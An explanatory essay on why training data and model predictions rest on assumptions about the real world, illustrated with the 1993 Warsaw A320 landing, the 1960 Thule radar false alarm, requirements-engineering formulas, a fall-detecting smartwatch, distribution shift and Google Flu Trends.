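# Why training data and model predictions can fail as assumptions about the real world

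## 1960 to 1997: Software sees only its inputs

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples. Developers collect records of past cases and run a program that adjusts a mathematical function, the model, until its outputs match the answers in those records. The records are called training data, and the model's output for a new case is called a prediction. A spam filter, for instance, is built from old emails that people marked as spam or not spam. Its prediction for a new email is a number or a yes-or-no answer, which another part of the mail program uses to move the message or leave it alone.

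A model of this kind handles only data, so whoever builds a system around it has to assume that the data mean what they seem to mean and that acting on the predictions will have the intended effect. These are assumptions about the world, so checks inside the software cannot show whether they are true. When one of them is false, the software can do exactly what its designers asked while the system as a whole does harm. Software engineers met this problem well before machine learning became common, and they still teach the case of a plane crash that involved no machine learning.

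### The landing at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993 Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320 with 70 people on board, landed at Warsaw while a storm front was crossing the airfield. The pilots had heard three warnings of windshear, a sudden change of wind along the approach, and had added speed as a precaution. The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) gives the aircraft's speed as 158.8 knots as it descended through 50 feet. This was about 29 knots above the manual's reference speed of 130 for its weight, although the report puts the excess at about 20 knots on one page and about 30 on another. The tower had reported a light wind from ahead and to the right, but the front had turned the wind around. At touchdown the aircraft had a tailwind of 18 knots, against an operating limit of 10, and heavy rain had left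 a layer of water on the runway.

An airliner slows down with wheel brakes, ground spoilers and thrust reversers. Ground spoilers are panels that rise out of the wing and destroy its lift, so that the aircraft's weight settles on the wheels. Thrust reversers turn the engines' airflow forwards. Either device would be dangerous if it opened in flight, so the A320's software blocked both until sensors indicated that the aircraft was on the ground. The commission gives a separate rule for each:

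- The ground spoilers extend if the shock-absorbing struts of both main landing gears compress, which takes a load of at least 6,300 kg on each strut, or if the wheels of both main gears turn faster than 72 knots.
- The thrust reversers deploy only if both struts compress. Wheel speed does not count.

The crew could not override either rule. From the flight recorder the commission reconstructed what followed.

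| Time (UTC) | Distance past start of runway | Ground speed | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:33:48 | 770 m | 170 knots | Right main gear touches the runway |
| 15:33:51 | 1,028 m | 164 knots | Nose gear touches |
| 15:33:52 | 1,112 m | 164 knots | Reverser levers at full |
| 15:33:57 | 1,525 m | 154 knots | Left main gear registers contact |
| 15:33:59 | 1,680 m | 148 knots | Spoilers fully out |
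| 15:34:02 | 1,900 m | 132 knots | Reversers at full power |
| 15:34:19 | 2,800 m | 72 knots | End of runway |

The aircraft hit an embankment ninety metres past the end of the runway and caught fire. The pilot in the right-hand seat, who was assessing his colleague, died on impact. One passenger died of carbon monoxide poisoning.

The left landing gear registered contact nine seconds after the right gear first touched the runway. The pilot had banked the aircraft to the right against the crosswind, so it came down on one leg, and the excess speed kept weight off the other. Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, estimated how much of the weight the wings were still carrying. At 149 knots, roughly the speed at which the nose wheel came down, lift supported 49.5 tonnes of an aircraft that weighed just under 59. That left 9.3 tonnes on the whole landing gear, but the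 rule required 6.3 tonnes on each of two struts, or 12.6 in total. Even in a perfectly level landing, the struts would have taken about four seconds to reach that load. The spoilers are meant to remove this lift, but the rule kept them shut until most of the excess lift had gone by itself.

The pilots also misjudged the contact. The commission thinks the bounce of the right gear gave them the false impression that both gears had touched down.

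Many people know a simpler version of the accident, which Christian Kästner, a software engineering researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, tells in *Gathering Requirements*, a chapter of his textbook on building products with machine learning. In his version, a single rule allows the reversers to work if there is enough weight on each landing gear or the wheels are turning faster than 72 knots. Another version, which goes back to the software engineer Michael Jackson, mentions only the wheels. Van Lamsweerde repeats it in *From Worlds to Machines*, as do Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023) in *A reference model for requirements engineering*. In that version, the tyres were aquaplaning, sliding on a film of water instead of turning, and the software treated still wheels as a sign that the plane was in the air.

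Under the rule the commission printed, the reversers did not depend on wheel speed; the left strut kept them shut. Aquaplaning weakened the braking, probably from the start of the landing roll. It may also have affected the spoilers' wheel-speed condition, but that condition required both gears, and the left one registered no contact for nine seconds. Leyman gives another version of the logic, in which one loaded main gear plus sufficient wheel speed would have released both devices. Because the sources do not fully agree, the official rule is the safest one to follow.

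Short accounts also tend to leave out the weather and the pilots. The commission listed the crew's decisions first among the causes, since the crew could still have broken off the landing. It also listed the design that limited the use of the braking devices, and a manual that gave no landing distances for the increased speed. Leyman removed one factor at a time from his numerical reconstruction. Without the delay in the spoilers and reversers, the aircraft would have stopped after 2,745 m. With the delay, but with the speed at 50 feet reduced to 20 knots above reference, it would have stopped after 2,700 m. The runway was 2,800 m long, so either change would have been just enough, though he "guesstimated" some of the numbers. The software rule was therefore one of several things that all had to go wrong for the aircraft to overrun the runway.

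### Requirement, specification, assumption

Requirements engineering is the branch of software engineering that works out what a system should achieve before anyone builds it, and its vocabulary shows which part failed. The *world* is the people, objects and events that a system is there to affect: the aircraft, its crew, the runway, the rain. The *machine* is the software, which handles only input and output data. A *requirement* (REQ) is a statement of what should happen in the world. A *specification* (SPEC) is a statement of which outputs the software should give for which inputs. An *assumption* (ASM) is a claim that links the data to the world, such as "this strut signal means that the aircraft has landed". Kästner writes the relation between them as

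ASM ∧ SPEC ⊨ REQ

The symbol ∧ means "and", and ⊨ means "guarantees", so the requirement holds in every situation where the assumptions and the specification both hold. Programmers are separately responsible for writing code that meets the specification, and a failure to do so is an ordinary bug.

For the thrust reversers the argument runs like this:

- REQ: the reversers can deploy if and only if the aircraft is on the runway.
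- SPEC: the software permits deployment if and only if both strut signals read "compressed".
- ASM: both strut signals read "compressed" if and only if the aircraft is on the runway, and the reversers obey the software.

The specification and the assumption together imply the requirement. At Warsaw the software met its specification exactly, but the assumption held in only one direction. Whenever both struts were under load, the aircraft was on the runway, but for nine seconds the aircraft was on the runway without both struts under load. Kästner states the requirement only as a ban on reverse thrust in the air, and calls it good. The Warsaw landing did not violate that requirement. The failure appears only when the requirement also covers the ground, where the pilot needs the reversers and must be able to use them.

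When an assumption is false, the requirement is no longer guaranteed, but it may still hold by luck or because something else prevents an accident. An assumption can also be true only within a range. Leyman estimated that the A320's logic worked at up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed, but the software's input data did not indicate this limit. Airbus's manual allowed pilots an extra 15 knots, which left a margin of 8. Lufthansa's manual allowed 20, which left a margin of 3 in weather that could bring much larger gusts.

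### The moon over Thule

The strictest method available for checking software in the 1980s was program verification, the mathematical proof that a program is correct. In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), Brian Cantwell Smith argued that such a proof could not have caught an assumption like this one. Smith, who worked on computing and philosophy at Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory and at Stanford, presented the paper at a meeting of physicians about unintended nuclear war.

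Smith's example was a false alarm on 5 October 1960, when the American early-warning radar station at Thule in Greenland indicated a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The officers who conferred about it were sceptical because the system was new, tensions were not especially high, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was in New York. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar signals back to earth. (Smith took the story from a book that cites newspaper reports of December 1960.) Would the alarm have stayed silent if somebody had proved the warning program correct beforehand?

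In Smith's account, the designers of any program first form a model of its subject, in the everyday sense of a simplified picture. The model has to leave things out, because otherwise nobody could compute with it. Traffic lights of the time, for example, detected cars by their metal, and cyclists waited in vain because bicycles contain too little iron to be detected. The designers then use the model's terms to write a specification of the behaviour they want and a program that produces it. A proof of correctness compares these two formal texts, showing that any system that obeys the program will satisfy the specification. Smith proposed calling the result "relative consistency" and dropping the word "correctness".

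That leaves two gaps. One is between the specification and what its author wanted, which Smith illustrates with arithmetic. Suppose the specification is to take a number C and produce A and B such that A × B = C. Someone writes a program and proves that it meets the specification, then tries it on 14, expecting 2 and 7, and gets 1 and 14. The author adds that neither A nor B may equal 1. The next version returns −1 and −14, and the proof is still valid. A patient author can work through gaps like this at a desk.

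The other gap is between the designers' model of the world and the world itself, and the proof does not cover it. Thule's program did what its designers' model called for, but the model left out the moon. A proof would not have revealed the omission. Smith argued that simulation does no better, because a simulator is another program built on the same model. Only use in the real setting tests the model itself, and nobody wants to run that test on a system meant to fight a nuclear war.

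More careful designers might have thought of the moon, but it is hard to believe that care alone could produce a complete list of such possibilities. Smith shows the difficulty by asking his readers to write a contract for a refrigerator that rules out every unacceptable one, including one that flings projectiles when the door opens. His argument about what a proof can establish is sound, but he doesn't measure how often systems fail because their designers' picture of the world is wrong and how often they fail because of plain bugs. He asserts that wrong pictures are a common cause, based on a handful of cases.

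One of those cases is closer to machine learning than the moon case is. An operator loaded a training tape simulating a full-scale Soviet attack onto a computer that happened to take over when the main machine developed a fault. For some tense moments, the staff thought the attack was real. The data on the tape were good, but they didn't describe the sky that day.

### What Jackson and Zave added

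Smith had described a gap and said that no theory of it existed. Over the following decade Michael Jackson, working partly with the computer scientist Pamela Zave, gave engineers a way to write down the assumptions they were using to fill it. Jackson distinguished the world from the machine in a lecture called *The World and the Machine* (Jackson, 1995) and gave a fuller account in *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997). Software and the world meet only in what he calls shared phenomena, which are events and states that belong to both, such as the position of a switch that a program can read. Customers almost always care about something farther from the software, and an engineer needs facts about the world in between to connect the switch to it.

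His example is a lift. The customer wants the car to stop level with the floor, but the software can only read a sensor and switch a motor. Two facts about the lift connect what the software does to what the customer wants: the sensor turns on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car travels a further 8 inches after the motor stops. So a program that cuts the motor when the sensor turns on will halt the car a quarter of an inch below the floor. If wear in the machinery stretches those 8 inches to 9, the same program, still meeting its specification, will halt the car three quarters of an inch too high.

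Jackson separated two kinds of statement that engineers used to mix: wishes, which the machine must make true, and facts, which hold whatever the machine does. He called the relevant part of the world the environment and wrote E, S ⊢ R, where E is the facts about the environment, S is the specification and R is the requirement. The formula means that the requirement must follow from the specification and those facts, with no further knowledge of the world. Zave recalls that she and Jackson felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they understood such matters better. This work led to their 1997 paper, "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering". Godfrey and colleagues, who teach the subject at the University of Waterloo, call the formula the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula and replace E with D, for domain knowledge. Kästner writes the same idea as ASM ∧ SPEC ⊨ REQ.

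Some of Jackson's further points matter more for learned systems than they did for lifts.

Every term that refers to the world needs what he calls a designation, an informal but careful rule for recognising the thing it refers to. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a panel light indicated that a valve was shut when it was open. The light showed whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that worked the valve. Nobody had defined "valve shut", so a signal about the electromagnet was taken as a fact about the valve. The light was a *proxy*, a recorded quantity that stands in for the one that matters.

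He also observed that some requirements cannot be met by any software, because the shared phenomena carry too little information. For example, a lift cannot cancel the request of a passenger who has stepped out early if no sensor can tell one passenger from another, so the building needs another sensor. The facts in E must also describe the world as it will be once the machine is running, which is hard to predict where the machine changes people's habits.

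Van Lamsweerde later split E into facts that cannot fail, such as physical laws, and assumptions that can. He divided the assumptions into hypotheses about things and expectations of people. His example is a car that releases its handbrake automatically. The designers assume that the engine revs up if and only if the driver presses the accelerator, and that the driver presses it if and only if he or she wants to set off. On a hot day, the air conditioning starts, the engine revs up to power it, and the handbrake releases although nobody intends to drive. Each inference in the design is valid, but the first assumption is false because the air conditioning can also make the engine rev up.

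When the formula fails, Godfrey and colleagues list three possible repairs: make the software do more, secure more facts about the world, or require less. The responses to the Warsaw accident illustrate the first two. Leyman notes that the specification changed for the later Airbus A330 and A340, whose rule accepts one main gear plus the nose gear. He had also heard informally that Lufthansa told crews to land with less flap in extreme weather, and that Airbus had introduced logic to shed part of the lift immediately on touchdown. Both of these measures keep the assumption about the struts and change the landing to make it true. Kästner quotes Jackson on this kind of remedy, writing that many problems need "not just engineering in the world, but also engineering of the world".

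### From world to action through a learned model

A system with a learned model has more steps between an event in the world and the system's action than the A320 had. First, a sensor or a person records the event. A person or an automatic process then attaches a *label*, the recorded answer that the model will learn to predict. Developers gather labelled records into training data and fit a model to them. The model turns a new record into a prediction, and a *decision rule* (a threshold, a policy or a person's judgement) turns the prediction into an action.

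Fitting is the part with the mathematics. Write x for the recorded inputs of one example, y for its label, and f for the model, a function with adjustable numbers θ. Training looks for the θ that makes the average error over n examples as small as possible:

minimise over θ: (1/n) · [ L(f(x₁; θ), y₁) + … + L(f(xₙ; θ), yₙ) ]

Here L is a loss function, which measures how far a prediction is from the label. Every term in the formula is recorded data, except the functions the developers chose and the numbers they tune. The computation runs the same way even if y doesn't match what happened or x comes from a loose sensor.

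Kästner's running example is a smartwatch for elderly people that detects falls and calls for help through the wearer's phone. It detects a fall from its accelerometer and gyroscope, which measure acceleration and rotation. The table marks each link in the chain for this watch.

| Link | In the watch | Status |
|---|---|---|
| World → sensor or person | A fall moves the wrist, and the sensors pick the movement up | Assumption |
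| Sensor or person → record | The watch stores the readings under the right time and wearer | Assumption |
| Record → label | Somebody marks the readings "fall" or "no fall", and is right | Assumption |
| Labelled records → training data | The chosen examples resemble the falls to come | Assumption |
| Training data → fitted model | A program minimises the error | Computation |
| Fitted model → prediction | The model computes "fall detected" from new readings | Computation |
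| Prediction → decision rule | "Fall detected" is the right ground for deciding to call | Assumption |
| Decision rule → action | The phone places the call | Assumption |
| Action → world | Help reaches the person who fell | Assumption |

Two of the nine links lie wholly inside the software, where developers can inspect them as closely as they like. Kästner remarks that engineers generally focus mostly on implementation mistakes, for which they have plenty of testing tools, but that wrong assumptions seem the more pressing problem in almost every discussion of safety and fairness. This is a practitioner's judgement, unsupported by a count.

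The first two links in the table apply twice to a learned model. On the A320, the assumption about the struts came in once, through the live signals during the landing. With a learned model, the same sort of assumption comes in when the sensors produce the training records, perhaps years earlier and on other people's wrists, and again when they produce the readings that the running watch has to classify. Both sets of readings have to mean what the developers think they mean, and they have to mean the same thing as each other. If a new strap lets the watch slide on the wrist, its readings could stop matching the training records, even though those records are still true.

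Developers usually judge a model by holding some labelled records back from training and counting how often its predictions match the labels. In Smith's terms this is a better test than a simulation, because the records came from the world rather than from someone's idea of it. But predictions and labels are both data, and comparing them doesn't check either against what actually happened. If wearers systematically mislabel a certain kind of fall, a model that repeats the mistake is scored as correct.

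A little probability shows how much such a score can cover. If the assumptions and the specification together guarantee the requirement, then whenever the requirement fails, at least one of them has failed. It follows that

P(REQ fails) ≤ P(SPEC fails) + P(ASM₁ fails) + … + P(ASMₖ fails)

For the watch, the model's error rate affects the first term. In an invented example, the model misses 2% of the falls that the watch records, and wearers have left the watch in a drawer for 15% of all falls. A perfect model would remove only the 2% term. The sum of the two terms is an upper limit, and other failures in the chain would add more terms. Van Lamsweerde noted that engineers had little support for handling requirements of the form "in at least X% of cases", and requirements for a learned model can hardly take any other form.

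### What the fall-detecting watch takes for granted

The requirement for the watch is that emergency responders get a call when the wearer has fallen. Part of the specification is as explicit as anything in the A320: thirty seconds after the model reports a fall, the controller issues the call, unless the wearer has pressed a button that says "I'm fine". Between the two stands a list of assumptions, most of which Kästner spells out. For the running watch they include these:

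- The sensors report the watch's movement correctly, and the watch is on the right person's wrist. Someone could shake a watch on a bedside table while its owner sleeps.
- The satellite position is the place of the fall, indoors as well as outdoors.
- The wearer entered the emergency contact correctly.
- A press of "I'm fine" means that the wearer is fine.
- The phone network is up, even in bad weather, and the people who get the call come.

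The training data add further assumptions. Suppose the developers retrain the model on readings from watches in use, and label a reading as a false alarm whenever the wearer presses "I'm fine". An elderly man falls and, out of embarrassment, presses the button from the floor. Because the system wrongly assumes that he did not fall, his watch calls nobody, and later versions of the model learn that movements like his are not falls. Kästner suggests giving the wearer separate answers for "I did not fall" and "I do not need help right now".

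The developers might also have collected their data on falls in one network of senior homes, then sold the watch to people whose homes have plush carpets, on which a fall produces a different pattern of acceleration. That would be a *distribution shift*, a difference between the cases a model was trained on and the cases it is used on. Or repeated false alarms might lead people to take the watch off for gardening, so that later training data contain even fewer reliable examples of gardening and the false alarms there get worse. That would be a *feedback loop*, in which a model's predictions change the records later used to train it.

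### Examples in place of a written rule

The bad premises about the struts and the carpets have the same logical form, but they get into their systems differently. Somebody at Airbus had to choose 6,300 kg and 72 knots and write them down. Writing "both struts" into a rule gives a designer a chance to ask what happens when a plane lands on one. Because the rule existed in words and numbers, the commission could also print it, check it against the flight recorder, and recommend that Airbus study an emergency override.

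The developers of a fall detector never write the corresponding line, because nobody knows how to state, in terms of accelerations, what separates a fall from a swat at a fly. That is why they use machine learning. Kästner instead specifies that the model should report a fall when the readings are similar to previously provided training data, so examples replace the rule. Godfrey and colleagues note that the requirement and the domain knowledge in their formula were always informal, because they describe the real world, but the specification used to be exact. They add that the specification becomes informal too in learned systems.

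A hand-written rule about accelerations would contain its own bad guesses about how people fall, and a model fitted to several thousand real falls may avoid many of them. With learning, designers also don't have to assume that someone can put the pattern into words. Learning replaces only part of the hand-written design, since the thirty seconds, the button and the call are as explicit as before. But the developers now rely on assumptions about sensors, labels and the choice of examples, and the fitting program runs whether or not anyone has thought about them.

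If engineers in 1993 had trained a model to recognise when an aircraft is on the ground, they would have needed a label for every moment of thousands of recorded landings. The easiest source would have been the strut switches already on board. A good model would have learned to predict the switches, matching them almost perfectly on held-out landings. After a touchdown like Warsaw's, it would probably have kept the reversers shut for as long as the switches did. The mistake would have been hard to find, because the model would have contained a large table of fitted numbers instead of an explicit "both struts" rule, and its test score would have been excellent. The assumption that the switches show when an aircraft is on the ground would have entered through the choice of label, which somebody may have made quickly because the data were available.

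## 2000 to 2022: Training data as a sample of the cases to come

The developers of the fall-detecting watch assume that future falls will resemble the falls in their records. Statisticians have stated this assumption precisely, which makes it possible to work out how far a good test score can be trusted when the assumption fails.

### One source for past and future cases

Each case has recorded inputs x and a correct label y. For the watch, x is a few seconds of sensor readings and y is "fall" or "no fall". A probability distribution P gives the share of cases with each combination of x and y. The usual assumption is that the training records, the test records and all future cases come from the same P, and that no case influences another. Statisticians call such cases independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d.

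Ben-David (2012), a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, points out in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* that most of the mathematical guarantees in machine learning rest on this assumption. On his research page, he says it may be a good approximation for some tasks, but he thinks that in many practical applications nobody can justify it.

The expected error of a model f under P is its average loss over everything the source can produce:

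R_P(f) = sum over all x and y of P(x, y) · L(f(x), y)

If the loss L is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, R_P(f) is the error rate, which a test on held-out records can estimate closely. With 2,000 independent test records and a true error rate of 4%, the estimate will be within about one percentage point of the true rate 95% of the time.

After the sale, the watch meets cases from a distribution that may be different. Call it Q:

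R_Q(f) = sum over all x and y of Q(x, y) · L(f(x), y)

The error that matters to the wearers is R_Q. If Q equals P, then R_Q equals R_P, and the test estimates both. If Q differs from P, a larger test set only makes the estimate of R_P more precise.

The independence assumption can also fail. If the 2,000 test records come from twenty wearers who also supplied the training records, a model can score well partly because it fits how those twenty people move, and the margin of one percentage point no longer applies to anyone else.

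### Three kinds of change

There are two ways to split a distribution into parts:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

The vertical bar means "given", so P(y | x) is the chance of each label for a case with inputs x. The split lets us say which part has changed between training and use.

| What changes | What stays the same | Usual name | In the watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| How common each input is | The chance of each label, given the input | Covariate shift | More wearers take up gardening, but any given reading is as likely to be a fall as before |
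| How common each label is | The inputs that go with each label | Prior shift or label shift | Falls are rarer than in the test data but look the same on the sensors |
| The chance of each label, given the input | Possibly the mix of inputs | Concept shift | A jolt that used to mean sitting down heavily now often means a fall |

"Covariate" is a statistical term for an input. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates covariate shift with a model that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to classify cartoons. Terminology varies, and *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, 2019) lists three names in use for a growing gap between the test data and the data in operation.

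The kinds also overlap, as *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) explains for the first two. When falls become rarer, the mix of sensor readings changes too, and an ambiguous reading is less likely to come from a fall. The term "concept shift" makes sense only when the link between readings and falls has changed by more than the new frequency of falls explains.

Knowing what causes what can help in choosing between these assumptions. *Dive into Deep Learning* recommends assuming covariate shift when the inputs cause the label. But with the watch, a fall causes the readings, so it is more natural to expect that falls will look the same and only their frequency will differ.

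Even this expectation can fail, as it would in the homes with plush carpets. A fall on carpet might produce a soft jolt that never occurred in the training records. The inputs have then changed, and the model's answer is a guess. Or the records might contain many soft jolts, all from people dropping into armchairs and all correctly labelled "no fall". In a carpeted home the same jolt is often a fall, so the link between jolts and labels has changed, and the model will label those falls "no fall" with high confidence.

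### When falls are rare

If falls become less frequent, most of a fall detector's alarms can become false even if the detector stays the same. Suppose it detects 95% of falls (its sensitivity) and gives a false alarm on 2% of other events. Its developers made one in ten events in the test set a fall so that they would have enough falls to count. In ordinary use, one event in a thousand is a fall.

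| | Test set | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Events | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Falls | 10,000 | 100 |
| Falls detected | 9,500 | 95 |
| False alarms | 1,800 | 1,998 |
| All alarms | 11,300 | 2,093 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 84% | 4.5% |

About five in six alarms are correct in the test, but only one in 22 is correct in use. The model's overall accuracy still rises slightly, from 97.7% to 98.0%, because it rarely misclassifies non-falls and they make up a larger share of cases in use. A team that tracked only accuracy would think the watch was working well while families were learning to ignore its calls.

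An alarm multiplies the odds of a fall by 0.95 / 0.02, or 47.5. In the test set, the odds start at 1 to 9 and rise to about 5 to 1. In use, they start at 1 to 999 and rise only to about 1 to 21. To make 84% of the alarms right again without missing more falls, the developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate by a factor of 111, to one in about 5,500 events.

If they know the new frequency, they can at least correct the model's probabilities. They divide the odds it gives by 111, which turns a reported 84% into 4.5%. This accounts for the new frequency, but it doesn't make the model any better at distinguishing a fall from a swat at a fly. They also may not know the new frequency. *A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (2020) says that in prior shift, the frequency of each label in the new setting is usually unknown. For covariate shift, it assumes that the new distribution of inputs is known.

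### Weighting old records to resemble new ones

Knowing the new inputs makes a different correction possible. The statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira analysed it in 2000, and it is now usually called importance weighting. The idea is to count a training record more heavily if its kind is more common in the new setting. It takes three steps:

1. Collect inputs from the new setting. They don't need labels.
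2. For each training record, estimate the ratio w(x) = Q(x) / P(x), which shows how much more common its inputs are in the new setting than in the old one.
3. Multiply the record's loss by w(x), and fit the model to the weighted records.

The justification takes two lines of algebra. If the link between inputs and labels is the same in both settings, then Q(y | x) can be replaced by P(y | x), and

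R_Q(f) = sum of Q(x) · P(y | x) · L(f(x), y)
= sum of P(x) · P(y | x) · w(x) · L(f(x), y)

The second line is an average over the old distribution, which developers can estimate from the records they have.

Suppose 80% of the training events happened on hard floors and 20% on carpet, and the proportions are reversed in the new homes. Suppose also that the floor type can be inferred from the readings, perhaps from the wearer's footsteps. The model errs on 2% of hard-floor events and 12% of carpet events, so its error on the training distribution is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 12% = 4%. The weights are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for hard floors and 0.8/0.2 = 4 for carpet, so the weighted error is 0.8 × 0.25 × 2% + 0.2 × 4 × 12% = 10%. This is the expected error in the new homes, which the developers can calculate without labelling any new events. If they retrain with these weights, errors on carpet will count for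 more in the fitting.

The method needs some carpet records. If the training data contain none, P(x) is zero there and the ratio does not exist. If they contain only a few, those records get large weights and the result depends on a handful of cases. Statisticians often measure the loss of information by an effective sample size, (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights). In the example, 1,000 weighted records are worth about as much as 308 unweighted ones. According to *A Primer on Domain Adaptation*, covariate shift typically occurs because some kinds of case are costly or difficult to collect, so the records the method needs are often scarce.

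Above all, weighting relies on an unchanged link between inputs and labels. *TAFFY* (2026), which presents a model for tables of records, uses the same algebra in the opposite direction, to manufacture artificial shifts. It multiplies the original distribution by a factor b(x) that depends on the inputs alone:

new p(x, y) = b(x) · p(x, y) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For any given x, the factor is the same for every label, so it cancels and p(y | x) does not change. Weighting by x can therefore produce a pure covariate shift but cannot repair a concept shift. Suppose ten training records contain the same soft jolt, with nine labeled "no fall" and one labeled "fall". In the new homes, six in ten such jolts are falls. Any weight based on the jolt applies equally to all ten records, so falls remain one in ten after weighting.

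### What unlabelled data cannot settle

In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) studied learning from labelled records from the old setting and unlabelled inputs from the new one. They considered three assumptions that might make learning succeed: the inputs in the two settings are similar, some model in the family being fitted has a low error in both, and the link between inputs and labels is unchanged. They proved that if either of the first two is missing, the other two assumptions do not guarantee success, whichever algorithm is used.

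A small example illustrates such results. Suppose all the labelled records come from hard floors, and the unlabelled readings from carpeted homes form two new clusters of equal size, A and B. In one possible world, the readings in A are falls and those in B are not; in another, the reverse is true. The developers have the same data in both worlds, so any algorithm will produce the same model in both. If that model is right about A and B in one world, it is wrong about both in the other. The covariate-shift assumption holds in each world, since no reading means something different on carpet than on hard floors, but it does not help to classify kinds of reading that nobody has labelled.

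Ben David and colleagues found that weighting has the same weakness. For some pairs of tasks, developers can't use the training data to distinguish one from the other, yet weighting greatly improves the result on one and badly damages it on the other. So developers who see a smaller weighted error on old records can't be sure which of the two tasks they have.

Theory also offers limits on the damage. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, gives one that goes back to work by Ben-David and others from 2006 and 2010. Slightly simplified, it holds with high probability that

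R_Q(f) ≤ E + 2C · √(V / n) + D₁ + D₂

Here f is the fitted model, and E is the lowest error that any model in the family reaches on the old distribution. The next term accounts for chance variation in the sample, where n is the number of training records, V measures how flexible the model family is, and C is a constant. D₁ is the average difference between the old and new labelling rules, and D₂ is the distance between the old and new distributions of inputs. Since n appears in only one term, adding more records of the same kind does not change D₁ or D₂. Whether very large and varied datasets are an exception became an open question with language models. The bound is an upper limit, so the real error may be much lower.

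The direct solution is to obtain labels from the new setting. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Crammer and colleagues, 2010) examines how best to combine a few of these labels with many old records. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner) describes settings in which unlabelled data also provably help, though even under very strong assumptions the amount of data needed can grow without limit as the range of possible inputs grows.

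### Google Flu Trends

In November 2008, Google launched Flu Trends, which estimated how much flu there was in the United States from what people typed into its search engine. Google had a steady supply of new searches and could check its estimates against official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public-health agency. The CDC published its figures after a delay of one to two weeks, and Google hoped to produce estimates within a day.

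The CDC's figure, which Flu Trends estimated, was itself a proxy for flu. It was the share of visits to a sample of doctors that were for flu-like illness. *Monitoring Influenza Activity in the United States* defines flu-like illness as a fever of at least 37.8°C with a cough or sore throat and no other known cause. In studies that tested such patients during the flu season, between 20% and 70% had flu.

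Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, describe how they built it. They counted the 50 million most common American searches week by week from 2003, and tested each one separately for how well it matched the CDC's figures in nine regions. The 45 best went into a single total. Writing v for the share of doctor visits and s for the share of searches that belonged to the 45, they fitted

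logit(v) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(s) + error

where logit(v) is the logarithm of the odds v / (1 − v). The whole model had two adjustable numbers, once the program had chosen the searches.

The program had no information about what flu was, but the searches it ranked highest looked sensible. They were about complications such as pneumonia, remedies and symptoms. "High school basketball", whose season coincides with flu's, was further down the ranking, and "oscar nominations" was at number 81. Ginsberg and colleagues had left 42 weeks of data from 2007 and 2008 out of all the earlier steps. For those weeks, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures, where 1 would mean that the two rose and fell in perfect proportion.

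This was a proper test by the standards of the field, since it used data from after the training period. But the CDC had supplied no figures for weeks outside the flu season, so the researchers left those weeks out of the fitting. Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011) note in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* that the five years of data used to build and test the model contained only seasonal outbreaks. The test showed that a model fitted to several winters worked in another winter.

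In spring 2009 a new strain of flu, H1N1, spread from Mexico to the United States. From late March to early August, the correlation between Flu Trends and the CDC's figures was 0.29. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) calculated how far each series rose above its normal level for the time of year. The rise in Flu Trends was about 3% of the rise in the CDC's figures.

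Cook and colleagues, who worked at Google and the CDC, found that people were now searching for flu complications and their symptoms less than the number of doctor visits would have predicted. Those searches had made up 48% of the search volume in the model. Searches for "symptoms of flu" still followed the official figures, but searches for "symptoms of bronchitis" and "symptoms of pneumonia" fell below the level those figures predicted. People may also use different words when they have flu in summer. The official figures may have shifted too, since they count doctor visits and worried people with mild symptoms were going to the doctor more readily.

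In September 2009 Google replaced the model with one that used about 160 searches, most of them more closely related to flu itself. The new model had a correlation of 0.95 for the spring wave, but that wave was now part of its training data. Olson and colleagues found that in the live period that followed, up to March 2013, the model's estimates accounted for 73% of the variation in the national figures, compared with 94% in the period used for fitting.

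### Too much flu

The second large error was in the opposite direction, an overestimate. According to Olson and colleagues, the CDC's measure peaked at 6.1% of doctor visits in the winter of 2012–13, and Google's peaked three weeks later at 10.6%. Over the season, Google's estimates exceeded the normal level by 2.7 times as much as the CDC's did. They still accounted for 90% of the week-to-week variation, because they rose and fell at nearly the right times despite being far too high. The correlations that had made Flu Trends famous could not have revealed this kind of error.

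Accounts of its size differ, partly because they compare different weeks. *When Google got flu wrong*, a news report in *Nature*, put Google's estimate for the Christmas peak at almost double the CDC's. InformationWeek's *How Google Flu Trends Blew It* gives 10.56% against 4.52% for the week of 13 January 2013, which is well over double. (It calls these shares of the population, but they are shares of doctor visits.)

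The cause is still disputed. Google's explanation, in Copeland, Romano and colleagues (2013), *Google Disease Trends*, was that heavy news coverage had led worried people to search for flu. Ginsberg and colleagues had already warned that panic among healthy people could inflate the estimates. The news coverage was certainly heavy, and New York State had declared a public-health emergency.

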